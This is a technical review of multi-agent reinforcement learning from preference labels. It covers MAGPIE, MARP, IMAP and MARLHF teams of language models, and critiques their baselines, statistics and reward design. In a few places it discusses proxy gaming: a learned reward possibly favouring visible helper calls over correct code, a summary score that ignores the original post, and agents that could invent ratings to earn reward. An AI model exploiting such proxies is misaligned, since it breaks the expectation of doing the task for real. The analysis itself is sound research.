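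Zhu and colleagues report that the learned reward closely resembles rewards written by experts. But Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, plotted MAPT's predictions against the true reward on one map of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and concluded that MAPT had failed to reconstruct it. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit and the team fights units run by the game's built-in AI. One map is not enough to show which conclusion is right, and a reward model that is wrong about single steps can still train a good team, as Zhang and colleagues found in *Overcooked*.

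Kou and colleagues trace part of the problem to the labels. Suppose robots 1 and 2 do well in one attempt while robot 3 gets in their way, and in another attempt only robot 3 does its job. The annotator prefers the first attempt, so robot 3's good work is part of the rejected one.

When an attempt's score is a plain sum of predicted rewards over agents and steps, the Bradley–Terry loss does not separate the agents' contributions within a single comparison. If the reward model gives the winning attempt a probability $p$ of being preferred, the gradient pushes every predicted reward in that attempt up with strength $1-p$ and every predicted reward in the losing attempt down with the same strength. The model can learn which agents deserve credit only from many pairs, because useful behaviour appears more often in winning attempts.

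A simple calculation gives an idea of how weak the signal is. Assume that $n$ agents contribute independently to the difference between two attempts, and that their contributions follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal spread. The team label then agrees with the correct label for a given agent with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A team label is right about an individual member 75% of the time with two agents, 70% with three and 60% with ten. For one member of a team of ten, it is therefore about as useful as a label from an annotator who judges that member alone and is wrong 40% of the time.

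Labels for individual agents address this directly. Kang and colleagues' dual preference learning (DPM) keeps the team labels and adds rankings of the agents' actions at each step of the same attempt. The language model GPT-4o supplies these rankings. Kou and colleagues count $2T\binom{N}{2}$ such labels for a pair of attempts with $T$ steps and $N$ agents. With 20 steps, that is 400 labels for five agents and 1,800 for ten. The method also needs a detailed text description of each environment.

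Mu and colleagues object that comparing agents with each other assumes they have similar jobs. An annotator can't sensibly say whether a scout or a medic acted better at a given moment if their goals and available actions differ. The alternative is to compare the same agent's behaviour across two attempts. Kou and colleagues add labels of this kind to the team labels, which takes only $N$ extra labels for each pair of attempts. They report that their method beat ICQ, an algorithm that learns from recorded data, in some SMAC scenarios even though ICQ had the true reward. But their method also had information about individual agents that the team reward lacks.

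### MAGPIE against the true reward

Mu and colleagues' own method, MAGPIE, uses only agent labels. Their study comes closest in this section to a controlled comparison with a fixed reward. One team trains on MAGPIE's learned reward and the other on the true team reward. Both use QMIX, an algorithm in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a mixing network combines the estimates into a value for the team. The network is constrained so that raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's value.

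Three of the four tasks come from a simple two-dimensional world of agents and landmarks. Two of these, *Spread* and *Reference*, also appeared in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In the third, *Speaker-Listener*, a speaker that cannot move sees which landmark is the target and sends a signal to a listener, which has to go to that landmark. The fourth task simulates a phone production line with three stations, for mounting components, assembly and testing. A separate agent runs each station and chooses a low, medium or high speed. Higher speeds finish more phones but use more energy, and a fast station can overfill the next one's buffer.

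| Task | Agents | MAGPIE compared with QMIX on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Spread* | 3 | Slightly slower and slightly lower at the end |
| *Speaker-Listener* | 2 | Close throughout training |
| *Reference* | 2 | Fast early learning, then similar |
| Phone line | 3 | Similar final return |

Mu and colleagues report returns as curves averaged over five seeds, with bands for the standard error. With five runs, the standard error is about 45% of the standard deviation, so individual runs vary much more than the bands suggest. The results support the claim that training on comparisons comes close to training on a fixed reward, but they don't give a precise estimate of the gap.

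Segment length made little difference to the final result. On the phone line, the annotators compared segments of 5, 10 or 20 steps, and longer segments sped up learning slightly. MAGPIE also performed comparably to QMIX in *Spread* with up to six agents. Zhang and colleagues' method did worse than random play in a version of this game with seven agents, but it learned from recorded data and team labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

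Mu and colleagues also removed parts of MAGPIE in *Spread*. They found it essential to collect comparisons continuously and recalculate the rewards of stored experience after each update of the reward models. Adding the local rewards was also essential, since multiplying them led to much worse learning. This second result is less informative than it looks, because comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each local reward. The constant is harmless in a sum, but in a product it changes how much the other agents' rewards count and can even reverse their sign.

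The reward models added about 1% or less to training time. On *Reference*, for instance, MAGPIE took 13.6 hours and QMIX took 13.5. These times exclude the cost of labels, which a program supplied for free.

QMIX trained on the true reward is better described as a strong reference point than as an upper bound, the term Mu and colleagues use, because a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one, as Christiano and colleagues found on their robotics tasks. The reference point also depends on the algorithm. Mu and colleagues trained another algorithm, MATD3, on the true reward in *Speaker-Listener* and *Reference*, and in some cases it finished below MAGPIE. Someone who had used only MATD3 as the reference might have concluded that comparisons beat the true reward, when a better algorithm could explain the difference.

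#### A handicap for whole-team labels

MAGPIE also beat MAPT and a standard reward model trained on team labels, both in *Spread* and on the phone line. The comparison favored agent labels, so these results may overstate their advantage over team labels. Whenever the agents' annotators disagreed about a pair, Mu and colleagues gave the whole-team methods a random label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by too much information.

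The damage from this depends on how often the annotators disagree. If three annotators were independent, they would all agree on only a quarter of the pairs, and the other three quarters would get random labels. Real disagreement is probably rarer, since the agents share a task. People who find a comparison difficult also don't usually answer at random, especially when one attempt is much better overall.

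In a fairer test, the team labeled the winner would be the one whose agents have the higher total score under the annotators' rules. MAGPIE also adds up local rewards, so both methods would then optimize much the same objective. Any remaining advantage would come from more detailed labels.

### Reward design inside the annotator

MAGPIE's annotators are hand-written rules that score each agent's segment and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. In *Spread*, the rule measures distance to the landmarks and subtracts points for collisions, and the true reward uses the same two quantities. Learning a reward from these labels therefore mostly tests whether a neural network can recover a known formula from comparisons.

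In *Speaker-Listener*, the rule probably helps more than the true reward because it fixes the meaning of each signal in advance and gives each agent its own task. It favours a speaker whose signal matches the target, and a listener who moves precisely towards the landmark indicated by the signal. With only a shared reward for reaching the landmark, the agents would have to develop a code together. The speaker could learn whether a signal was useful only from where the listener went, and an untrained listener moves almost at random.

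The phone line's shared reward at each step is

$$r = 0.5\,n_{\text{complete}} - 1.0\sum_{i=1}^{3} o^i - 0.02\sum_{i=1}^{3} e_i,$$

where $n_{\text{complete}}$ counts finished phones, $o^i$ is the overflow at station $i$ and $e_i$ its energy use. One finished phone is worth 25 units of energy, and one item of overflow cancels two finished phones. The rules for the stations use the same ingredients. They favour throughput and finished phones and penalise overflow, with weights that depend on energy costs. Whoever wrote them had to decide how much these things matter, which is the task that comparisons were meant to avoid.

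In these experiments, the rules that label the comparisons contain nearly all of the reward design. Mu and colleagues present automatic rules as an advantage because they remove the cost of human labelling. But anyone who has such a rule could give its score to the agents directly. QMIX trained on the sum of the rule scores would be the natural extra baseline. If it did as well as MAGPIE, the comparisons would add nothing for a user who can write the rules. MAGPIE is more useful if experts can recognise good work at their own station but can't put a number on it, and the experiments include no such experts.

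With the other agents' positions held fixed in *Spread*, each agent's learned reward peaked near unoccupied landmarks. The model had therefore learned that the value of an agent's position depends on where its teammates are.

### When the default reward works against the group

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) report that a learned reward did much better than the environment's own. They used the game *Harvest*, in which five agents collect apples from a shared area. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, so a team that strips a patch loses future harvests. Agents can tag each other, which temporarily removes the tagged agent from the game. By default, an agent receives 1 point for each apple it eats and nothing otherwise.

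Their method, MARP, fits a single reward model that all the agents share. A program computes a social metric for every completed episode, and the episode with the higher value wins the comparison. The metrics come from earlier work on the game:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples eaten per time step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. If one of the five agents eats everything, it equals 0.2, and if all eat the same amount, it equals 1.
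- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Later is better.
- Peace is the share of the agents' time that they don't spend removed by a tag.

None of these metrics works well as the only goal. Five agents who eat only one apple each achieve perfect equality. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a team that harvests steadily scores about 500 for sustainability, but a team that waits and eats only during the last ten steps scores about 995. Caftory and colleagues therefore also multiply efficiency by one of the other metrics and label episodes by the product.

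Caftory and colleagues trained agents on the default reward with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from recent play. Under many different settings, the agents overharvested and never recovered. With MARP and the same algorithm, the agents learned to cooperate. Adding another metric to the goal raised that metric without lowering efficiency, across five runs per goal.

#### Why this is a different test

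The default reward gives each agent points for the apples it eats itself, not for the team's total. Suppose an agent finds a lone apple that would lead to three more if it were not eaten, and the other agents would probably eat those three. Eating the apple now earns the agent 1 point but leaves the group with 2 fewer. The agent should therefore eat it under the default reward but leave it under a shared team reward. MARP's efficiency labels favour the group, so MARP changes the goal as well as replacing a fixed reward with a learned one.

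Efficiency in this game is the sum of the agents' default rewards divided by the length of the episode, so a fixed reward for it could simply give every agent the sum at each step. PPO trained on this shared reward would be the relevant baseline for judging whether a learned reward can replace a fixed one. Without that baseline, it remains possible that the improvement comes entirely from rewarding the agents for the group's results.

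Part of the failure also comes from the algorithm. In a single run, Caftory and colleagues trained agents on the same default reward with DQN, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. These agents first collapsed in the same way, then gradually learned to avoid it, though this took many more steps. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once PPO agents become greedy, all their new data show greedy play, whereas MARP's store of up to 5,000 episodes may preserve evidence from before the collapse. This is plausible, but an experiment would have to separate the effect of stored experience from that of the changed goal.

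#### Credit assignment in *Harvest*

MARP's reward model takes one agent's view and action as input, but each label covers all five agents. Caftory and colleagues tried two ways of handling this. The joint method adds up the predicted rewards of all five agents and compares the totals of two episodes. The local method compares individual agents' trajectories and gives each one the label of its whole episode, so a greedy agent in a cooperative group gets the winning label. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, an episode's label would be right for a given agent only about 65% of the time.

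The joint model sensibly gave a lower reward for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one surrounded by four others. The local model's rewards showed no statistically significant difference in a similar test, although that test counted apples anywhere in the agent's view.

Even so, neither method consistently trained better teams. Caftory and colleagues point out that the agents share a reward model and tend to learn similar policies, so knowing who did what matters less. In a team with specialised roles, the local method's labels could do much more harm. A lone-apple test also covers only one aspect of the reward, and the local model may have learned another signal that was good enough for this game.

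In both methods, the loss gives extra weight to pairs of episodes with a large difference in the social metric. The methods therefore use information that a person would not provide by only saying which episode is better.

### Turning a final score into comparisons

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) includes a team trained on the same information that the annotator uses, which *Harvest* lacks. In its tasks, the team gets a single number at the end of each episode. A program compares these numbers and labels the episode with the higher number as the winner. The reward model trained on these labels then supplies a reward at every step.

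Bui and colleagues' first benchmark is SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft challenge with more varied scenarios. Teams of five or ten agents receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the other benchmark, MAMuJoCo, several agents control different joints of one simulated robot. The agents normally receive a reward at every step, but Bui and colleagues give them only the total at the end of the episode.

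The table shows means and standard deviations over five seeds for a selection of tasks. The SMACv2 scores are percentages of games won, and the robot scores are total rewards. "Two-stage" is the usual method, which fits a reward model to comparisons, and IMAP is Bui and colleagues' method. The methods in the first three results columns get feedback only from the end-of-episode score, and all four methods use versions of PPO with a shared critic.

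| Task | Final score only | Two-stage | IMAP, rule labels | IMAP, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 27.0 ± 6.0 | 44.0 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 2.8 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 21.4 ± 3.6 | 33.6 ± 2.8 | 37.8 ± 2.3 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0 ± 3.3 | 38.1 ± 5.6 | 46.8 ± 2.9 | 55.5 ± 3.1 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 23.1 ± 4.2 | 28.2 ± 4.2 | 38.2 ± 2.8 | 38.1 ± 3.1 |
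| *Hopper* | 189 ± 18 | 297 ± 19 | 361 ± 16 | – |
| *HalfCheetah* | 1,824 ± 182 | 2,479 ± 338 | 3,854 ± 359 | – |

The ordinary two-stage method beat direct training on the final score in all of these tasks, though only modestly in the two Terran ones. The labels contain no information beyond the final scores, so the advantage must come from how the method uses them. A critic trained on a score that arrives only at the end has to propagate that score back through the whole episode, while a learned reward can give credit along the way.

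Stored comparisons may also help when wins are rare. With win-or-loss labels, two lost games tie, so a team that never wins gives the reward model nothing to learn from. But one win among 100 games makes 99 informative pairs, and the reward model can be trained on them many times. PPO uses the win in one round of updates and then discards it. This could explain how the two-stage method reached 27% on a task where direct training ended at zero.

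Bui and colleagues argue that training a reward model on comparisons is more robust than training it to predict final scores. They don't test this, because none of their baselines uses a reward model trained to predict scores. Christiano and colleagues' single-agent results on this question were mixed.

#### Where IMAP's advantage comes from

IMAP doesn't fit a reward directly. It learns a value $Q$ for each joint action and a value $V$ for each state, and derives the reward from them as

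$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The reward is whatever the current action adds beyond the discounted value of where it leads. Both values are weighted sums of terms for the individual agents, so the method also yields a local reward for each agent. Bui and colleagues use these local rewards to give every agent its own learning signal, in place of a single signal for the whole team. A related baseline learns the same values but trains the agents by imitating high-value actions, an idea that Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, apply to recorded data. It did worse than the two-stage method in SMACv2.

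On the 10-against-10 maps, replacing IMAP's shared signal with individual ones raised its win rate from 31.7% to 33.6% in Protoss games, from 36.2% to 38.2% in Terran games and from 26.2% to 27.8% in Zerg games. These gains of about 2 points are roughly the size of the standard deviations. Replacing the two-stage method with the shared-signal version had already raised win rates by 10, 8 and 5 points. Most of the improvement on these maps therefore seems to come from how IMAP learns the reward, and little from dividing credit among agents, although Bui and colleagues call the individual signals crucial.

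The theory behind the individual signals also has a gap. Bui and colleagues state that the weighted sum of these signals equals the team's signal, but in their formula each agent's signal includes the full change in the team's value, divided by that agent's weight. The weighted sum therefore counts this change once for every agent. The method may still work well in practice, but this identity can't explain why.

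#### More information in the labels

A small language model, Qwen-4B, provided the labels for IMAP's last variant. These labels raised the win rate from 46.8% to 55.5% in the Terran game with five agents per side and made no difference with ten. Besides the final result, Bui and colleagues' sample prompt lists the health of every unit, the number of deaths and the length of the game, and it tells the model to prefer games in which allies stay healthy and enemies take damage.

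In their example, neither team wins, so a rule based on wins would call it a tie. The summaries show that one team has two survivors and has nearly killed the last enemy, while the other has no survivors and two enemies remain. An annotator with this information can teach the agents something about losing less badly. A short formula based on health and deaths could do so too, and without that formula as a baseline, it is unclear whether the language model's judgement contributed anything. Part of the reward design is now done in the prompt, much as part of it is done in MAGPIE's rules.

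### What labels computed from a score can establish

A learned reward can outperform a fixed one because the annotator had better information. The studies differ a great deal in how well informed their annotators were.

| Study | Basis of the labels | Reward for the comparison team |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | A rule for each agent's role | The shared task reward |
| Caftory and colleagues | A metric for the whole group | Each agent's own apples |
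| Bui and colleagues, rule labels | The final score | The same final score |
| Bui and colleagues, language-model labels | Health, deaths and game length | Win or loss |

Only the rule-labelled version of Bui and colleagues' experiment gives both teams the same information, but the comparison team gets it in an inconvenient form. The original step-by-step reward was available in MAMuJoCo, and training a team on it would have shown how far the learned reward makes up for withholding it. The two-stage team's 2,479 points in *HalfCheetah* could be close to what such a team would score or far below it.

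Computed labels are useful for finding failures because they are consistent and researchers can produce as many as they like. If a reward model can't train a good team with them, noisier labels from people are unlikely to help. Success with computed labels is harder to generalize to human annotators, who tire, disagree and sometimes notice things the score doesn't measure.

The number of labels also matters. Mu and colleagues collect 300 pairs per agent each time they update the reward models on the phone production line. If one iteration of their algorithm is one 250-step episode, their settings imply a total of 7,200 to 21,600 labels for the three agents. If people labeled these pairs as quickly as they labeled backflips for Christiano and colleagues, the work would take up to 8 hours at the low end and up to 24 at the high end. It would probably take longer, because judging a station's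 contribution to a production line is probably slower than judging a short clip of a robot.

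## Experiments with teams of language models

In the games, an agent makes many small moves in one episode, whereas a language model's action is a whole text and the team often gets only one turn. Liu and colleagues ran the MARLHF loop on four tasks in which two language models each write part of an answer, and compared the results with those of teams trained on the fixed reward. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether a learned reward can replace a fixed one for teams of language models.

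### Four tasks for two agents

All the models come from the Qwen family. The table gives their sizes in billions of parameters. The larger model does the whole task alone in the centralised version.

| Task | First agent writes | Second agent writes | Agents | Larger model | Training / test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | A short summary | A detailed summary | 1.7 + 1.7 | 4 | 250 / 250 |
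| Python problems | A helper function | The main function | 3 + 3 | 7 | 66 / 16 |
| Function calls | Some of the calls | The other calls | 4 + 4 | 8 | 160 / 40 |
| Travel plans | Cities, transport, accommodation | Meals, attractions | 4 + 4 | 8 | 60 / 22 |

The function-call requests come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for software tool use. Each request needs several calls, such as one weather lookup for each of two cities. The trips last at most five days and cover at most two cities. A program supplies an empty itinerary with seven fields per day, and the agents fill them in.

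In all four tasks, both agents receive the same request, but neither sees the other's answer. This matters most for function calls, because the two agents also get identical instructions. If a request needs two calls and each agent makes one at random, they cover both only half the time. A convention such as "the first agent takes the first call" would solve the problem, and training can produce one because the agents have separate parameters. Before training, the pair answered 12.8% of requests correctly, compared with 47.5% for a single 8-billion-parameter model. Letting the second agent read the first one's calls raised the pair's score to 25.5%.

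The reward model is a language model the same size as an agent, and it learns from very few comparisons. Each round keeps 4 pairs, which makes 16 in total if the main runs last four rounds, like Liu and colleagues' tests of different data stores. Christiano and colleagues used hundreds of labels for their simulated robots, but their reward network did not start with a language model's general knowledge.

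### Decentralised teams on the two rewards

The next table compares untrained teams with teams trained on each reward. CoLLM-CC, another algorithm from the same group, trains a critic that uses every agent's information, but the agents still act separately. Each score is a percentage averaged over five runs. "Helper used" is the share of programs in which `main` validly calls `aux`. A travel plan passes if it satisfies all the commonsense rules, such as scheduling each activity in the city where the travellers are that day. It succeeds if it also stays within the budget and meets the user's wishes.

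| Team | Summaries | Code pass rate | Helper used | Function calls | Travel pass | Travel success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 18.4 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 8.3 |
| MAGRPO, fixed reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 37.9 | 43.8 | 76.2 | 12.5 |
| CoLLM-CC, fixed reward | 95.2 | 75.2 | 39.7 | 53.4 | 84.3 | 25.0 |
| MARLHF, decentralised | 86.3 | 61.0 | 40.2 | 22.7 | 70.5 | 13.1 |
| MARLHF, centralised | 92.0 | 64.4 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 76.4 | 14.5 |

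Decentralised MARLHF uses MAGRPO as its learning algorithm, so these two teams differ mainly in the source of the reward. The learned reward helped on every task. On summaries, it produced 90% of the improvement that MAGRPO achieved over the untrained pair, compared with 52% for the code pass rate, 43% for the travel pass rate and 32% for function calls.

These differences plausibly arise because a reward model can work out more of the fixed reward from the text in some tasks than in others. The reward for summaries depends on lengths and word choice, which are visible in the answers. To score a program, the annotator runs unit tests, whereas the reward model must predict from the code alone whether it works. For function calls, the annotator compares the answer with a reference that isn't in the agents' prompts. Measuring each reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs would help test this explanation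 and show whether accuracy on function calls is low because the reference is missing or because 16 pairs are too few.

### Where the near match comes from

Liu and colleagues claim to come within 1% of MAGRPO on both summaries and the travel pass rate. The near match on travel came from the centralised system. The one on summaries, a score of 92.9, came from a decentralised pair trained with MADPO, the shortcut without a separate reward model. Decentralised MARLHF was 7.2 points behind on summaries. The claim is therefore based on the best of six set-ups for each task, and the best one differs between tasks.

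The function-call results support the reading that MAGRPO's scores come from a decentralised pair. MAGRPO's agents average 1.0 call each, like the agents in the decentralised MARLHF team, while the centralised systems average 2.5. The decentralised pairs probably leave out some of the calls that users ask for, which may explain why they get so many requests wrong. Each pair makes 2.0 calls per request, while single models, which are correct more often, make 2.3 to 2.5.

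#### A larger model starts higher

Centralised MARLHF beat decentralised MARLHF on every quality measure in the table, by as much as 15.8 points on function calls. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to more complete information. But their centralised team is a single model larger than each decentralised agent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of information from the effect of size.

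The larger models are also better before any training. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model passed 71.3% of the travel tests, slightly more than the decentralised pair after MARLHF. Training the centralised system on comparisons raised this by about 5 points, to 76.4%, while MAGRPO improved the smaller pair by 10 points. On function calls, the centralised MARLHF system scored 38.5%, below the untrained model's 47.5%. Part of that drop could come from the prompts, since the untrained model worked as a single agent and not as a coordinator.

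To judge the learned reward in a centralised system, one would compare it with MAGRPO training of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues trained such systems on all four tasks, but report the results only as dashed lines in graphs of normalised reward. Their results table lists no pass rates for these systems, and pass rates can't be calculated from the rewards.

Their single-agent baselines, which train one model about the size of the whole team on either reward, are a rough substitute. GRPO is the single-agent version of MAGRPO, PPO uses a critic, and RLHF is the single-agent two-stage method.

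| Training of the single model | Summaries | Code pass rate | Function calls | Travel pass | Travel success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 | 9.6 |
| GRPO, fixed reward | 91.7 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 74.5 | 25.0 |
| PPO, fixed reward | 94.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 73.2 | 14.5 |
| RLHF, learned reward | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 | 5.6 |

On code and the travel pass rate, the learned reward did as well as the fixed one or slightly better. On function calls, it was 1.9 points behind GRPO, compared with a gap of 21.1 points between the decentralised teams. But GRPO improved the single model's function calls by only 2.7 points, so the learned reward had little improvement to match. The decentralised pair had much more to gain because it had to learn how to divide the work.

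The travel scores also show that the ranking of RLHF and GRPO depends on the measure. RLHF scores slightly higher than GRPO on pass rate but far lower on success rate (5.6% against 25.0%), where it is even below the untrained model.

#### A stronger fixed-reward team

CoLLM-CC got better results from a fixed reward than MAGRPO did, reaching 84.3% on travel and 53.4% on function calls with the same small agents. Decentralised MARLHF trails these scores by 13.8 and 30.7 points, and the centralised MARLHF system trails by 7.9 and 14.9 points even with its larger model. A user who has a usable reward function and wants the best team should therefore train on that function. With the learned reward, however, CoLLM-CC did much worse than MAGRPO.

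### Two results in favour of the learned reward

Decentralised MARLHF scored higher than MAGRPO on use of the helper (40.2% against 37.9%) and travel success (13.1% against 12.5%). Liu and colleagues call this surprising, but the first question is whether the differences are real.

The test sets are tiny. One coding problem out of 16 is worth 6.25 points, so the lead in helper use is about a third of a problem. The lead in travel success is about an eighth of a trip. Both scores average five runs, but the results table doesn't give the spread between runs. A rough estimate is still possible. If every run produces one answer per test task and all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

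$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{5n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test tasks.

| Measure | Test tasks | MARLHF minus MAGRPO | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 40 | −21.1 | 4.6 |
| Code pass rate | 16 | −10.3 | 7.4 |
| Travel pass | 22 | −5.7 | 6.0 |
| Helper used | 16 | +2.3 | 7.7 |
| Travel success | 22 | +0.6 | 4.5 |

Only the gap in function calls is clearly larger than noise. The two results that favour the learned reward are far too small to distinguish from noise. The difference in travel pass rate is inconclusive by itself, although it is in the same direction as the larger gaps.

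These standard errors are probably too small for judging how the teams would do on new tasks, because all five runs use the same few problems. The number of travel plans is also uncertain. One plan per trip in each of five runs would make 110 plans, but 25.0% of 110 is 27.5, which is not a whole number of plans. The reported success rates of 4.2, 8.3, 12.5 and 25.0% match 1, 2, 3 and 6 successes out of 24 plans. If some scores are based on only 24 plans, a single plan changes the score by more than 4 percentage points.

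The fixed-reward team's 37.9% for helper use is also surprisingly low. In their earlier MAGRPO paper, Liu and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter models on the same problems, and the team earned 83.7% of the available cooperation reward. A program that never calls the helper earns none of that reward, so at least 84% of the programs must have called it. The new measure may be stricter, for instance by not counting programs that merely wrap the helper, but that would have to explain a very large drop. The other scores barely changed between the two papers, with the code pass rate going from 71.2% to 71.3% and the summary score from 94.5 to 93.5. A team that matches MAGRPO's new result on helper use may therefore still fall short of what the fixed reward can achieve.

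#### Does the learned reward favour visible teamwork?

Liu and colleagues suggest that their comparison data contain many answers of similar quality, such as correct programs that divide the work differently. Comparing these could teach the reward model finer distinctions than a broad score does. This is possible, but the labels come from the same fixed score, so the comparisons can't distinguish between answers that get the same score.

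A less favourable explanation is that the reward model may have learned to value a call to the helper more than correctness, because the call is easier to recognise in the text. When two programs pass the same tests, the label often depends on whether `main` makes real use of `aux`, which is worth 1.5 points. This bonus also makes collaborating programs more likely to be among the 4 winners that the method keeps. A team trained on such a reward would collaborate more and write worse code. The results are consistent with this, since decentralised MARLHF passed fewer tests than MAGRPO but called the helper slightly more often. One could test the explanation by adding a needless helper call to programs that already work and measuring how much the learned reward rises.

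### A third agent

Liu and colleagues also tried teams of three on two of the tasks. For function calls, the third agent had the same job as the others. For travel, one agent planned the meals and another planned the attractions.

| Measure | Agents | Untrained | After MARLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 2 | 12.8 | 22.7 |
| Function calls | 3 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Travel pass | 2 | 66.2 | 70.5 |
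| Travel pass | 3 | 63.1 | 72.6 |

On function calls, MARLHF improved the pair by 9.9 points but the team of three by only 0.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to harder credit assignment and to the reward model having to process longer text with no more comparisons to learn from. On travel, the gain rose from 4.3 points for the pair to 9.5 for the team of three. The prompts for the travel task specify which fields each agent should fill, whereas the function-calling agents have to work out how to divide the task, which is harder with a third agent.

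The paper doesn't report results for three-agent teams trained on the fixed reward. Those teams might also divide function calls poorly under MAGRPO, in which case the learned reward would not be the main problem.

### Selecting pairs with the hidden reward

Using the fixed reward to select the training pairs gives the method information that the labels lack. Each label ranks two answers to the same task, but choosing the 4 best winners out of 20 requires ranking answers to different tasks. Without the fixed reward, a human annotator would have to judge whether a decent plan for one trip is better than a decent plan for another.

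The selection rule also has side effects. It ranks pairs only by the winner's score, so a code pair scored 3.8 and 3.7 takes precedence over one scored 3.0 and 0.5, although the second pair differs much more clearly. The rule also favours easy tasks. If both attempts at a coding problem fail every test, that pair is unlikely to be selected, so the reward model learns mostly from problems the agents can already solve. More of these problems might be what a small team needs early in training, but they provide little evidence about what a better answer to a hard problem looks like.

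*SEPAL* (2026) also uses known answers, but filters pairs differently. It trains an actor that answers multiple-choice questions and a critic that gives feedback. It scores each piece of feedback by the fraction of correct answers the actor gives in ten attempts after reading it. It keeps a pair only if the two scores differ by at least 0.6, for example 9 correct answers out of 10 against 3. This avoids near-ties but requires the right answer to every training question. *SEPAL* also trains the models directly from the pairs, without a reward model, so its results don't settle how well MARLHF would work with such a filter.

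### Scores that ignore the original post

MARLHF came closest to fixed-reward training on summaries, which is also the task where the fixed reward says least about quality. The score runs from 0 to 3:

- The team gets 0.5 points if both summaries have at least 8 tokens (words or pieces of words).
- It gets up to 1.5 points for the right proportions. For full marks, the detailed summary has to be 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one and contain more than twice as many different words.
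- Up to 0.6 points depend on how much vocabulary the two summaries share.
- Up to 0.4 points depend on transition words, such as "however" or "for example".

None of these rules refers to the Reddit post, so two paragraphs about an unrelated subject could earn all 3 points. An accurate pair of summaries could lose half the points if the second is too short.

In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues describe the components as "simple approximations" of what a more complex reward model might measure. Some of them are easy to satisfy. The vocabulary rule gives full marks once the summaries share 3% of all their distinct words, excluding very common ones, and untrained agents already earned 98.3% of the points for it. Untrained agents scored only 25.9% for proportions, and training with MAGRPO raised this to 98.7%. The transition-word score rose from 56.5% to 78.5%, with some help from the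 prompt, which tells the second agent to use such words.

The team therefore learned mostly to make one summary longer than the other. A reward model can easily learn to reward this from a few comparisons, so the score of 86.3 is weak evidence that MARLHF could teach a team to write good summaries. A person comparing the same answers would presumably care whether they were accurate, so a reward model trained on that person's labels would have to learn a harder but more useful function.

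The rewards for the other tasks are closer to what users want, but they still include proxies. For function calls, up to 0.4 of the 2 available points depend on making the expected number of calls and dividing them evenly, though a user has no reason to care which agent made which call. For travel, Liu and colleagues assign 0.57 of 1 point to the quality of the itinerary. Budget and user preferences are only one of the quality checks, alongside completeness, consistent routes and variety in restaurants. This may be why MAGRPO raised the pass rate by 10 points but the success rate by only about 4.

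A learned reward could match these proxies poorly and still do better on what users want, but only if whoever provided the labels knew what users want.

### Other recent experiments

No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Recent work on similar teams mostly tests other changes. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, from the same laboratory, improves critic-based training on *Minecraft*, web search and tool use, and compares its method with simpler actor-critic methods. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) trains a critic and a generator to do part of the annotator's job by discussing two candidate responses and judging which is better.

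*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem as much of the work on preferences, which is that a team's final result gives little information about the value of any one message. The paper addresses this with a more informative fixed reward. The agents must choose the option with the highest total in a table of ratings, but each agent sees only part of the table. They can share ratings and ask each other for missing ones.

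A program calculates how likely each agent should consider the correct option $y^*$, given the information $K_i$ that agent $i$ has. It then adds up what Chen and colleagues call the team's surprisal:

$$\Phi(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i).$$

A message earns a reward for lowering this sum. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, each term falls by 1 and the message earns 2 points before adjustments. Repeating the rating earns nothing, because the teammates already know it. A question's reward depends on how much a truthful answer would help.

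This reward also needed corrections. An agent could invent a rating that happens to point to the correct option, so only true statements that the agent has evidence for can earn points. A true statement can also mislead temporarily, for example when the best option has one poor rating, so Chen and colleagues don't subtract points for it. They can make these corrections because the program has access to the whole table and to what every agent has seen.

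They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven collaboration tasks not used in training. All three improved on every task and had higher total scores than models trained in the same environment on the final team outcome alone. Testing on new tasks helps guard against proxies, because a team that has only learned to exploit the training score should gain little on other tasks. Liu and colleagues test their teams on new problems, but only of the kind the teams trained on.

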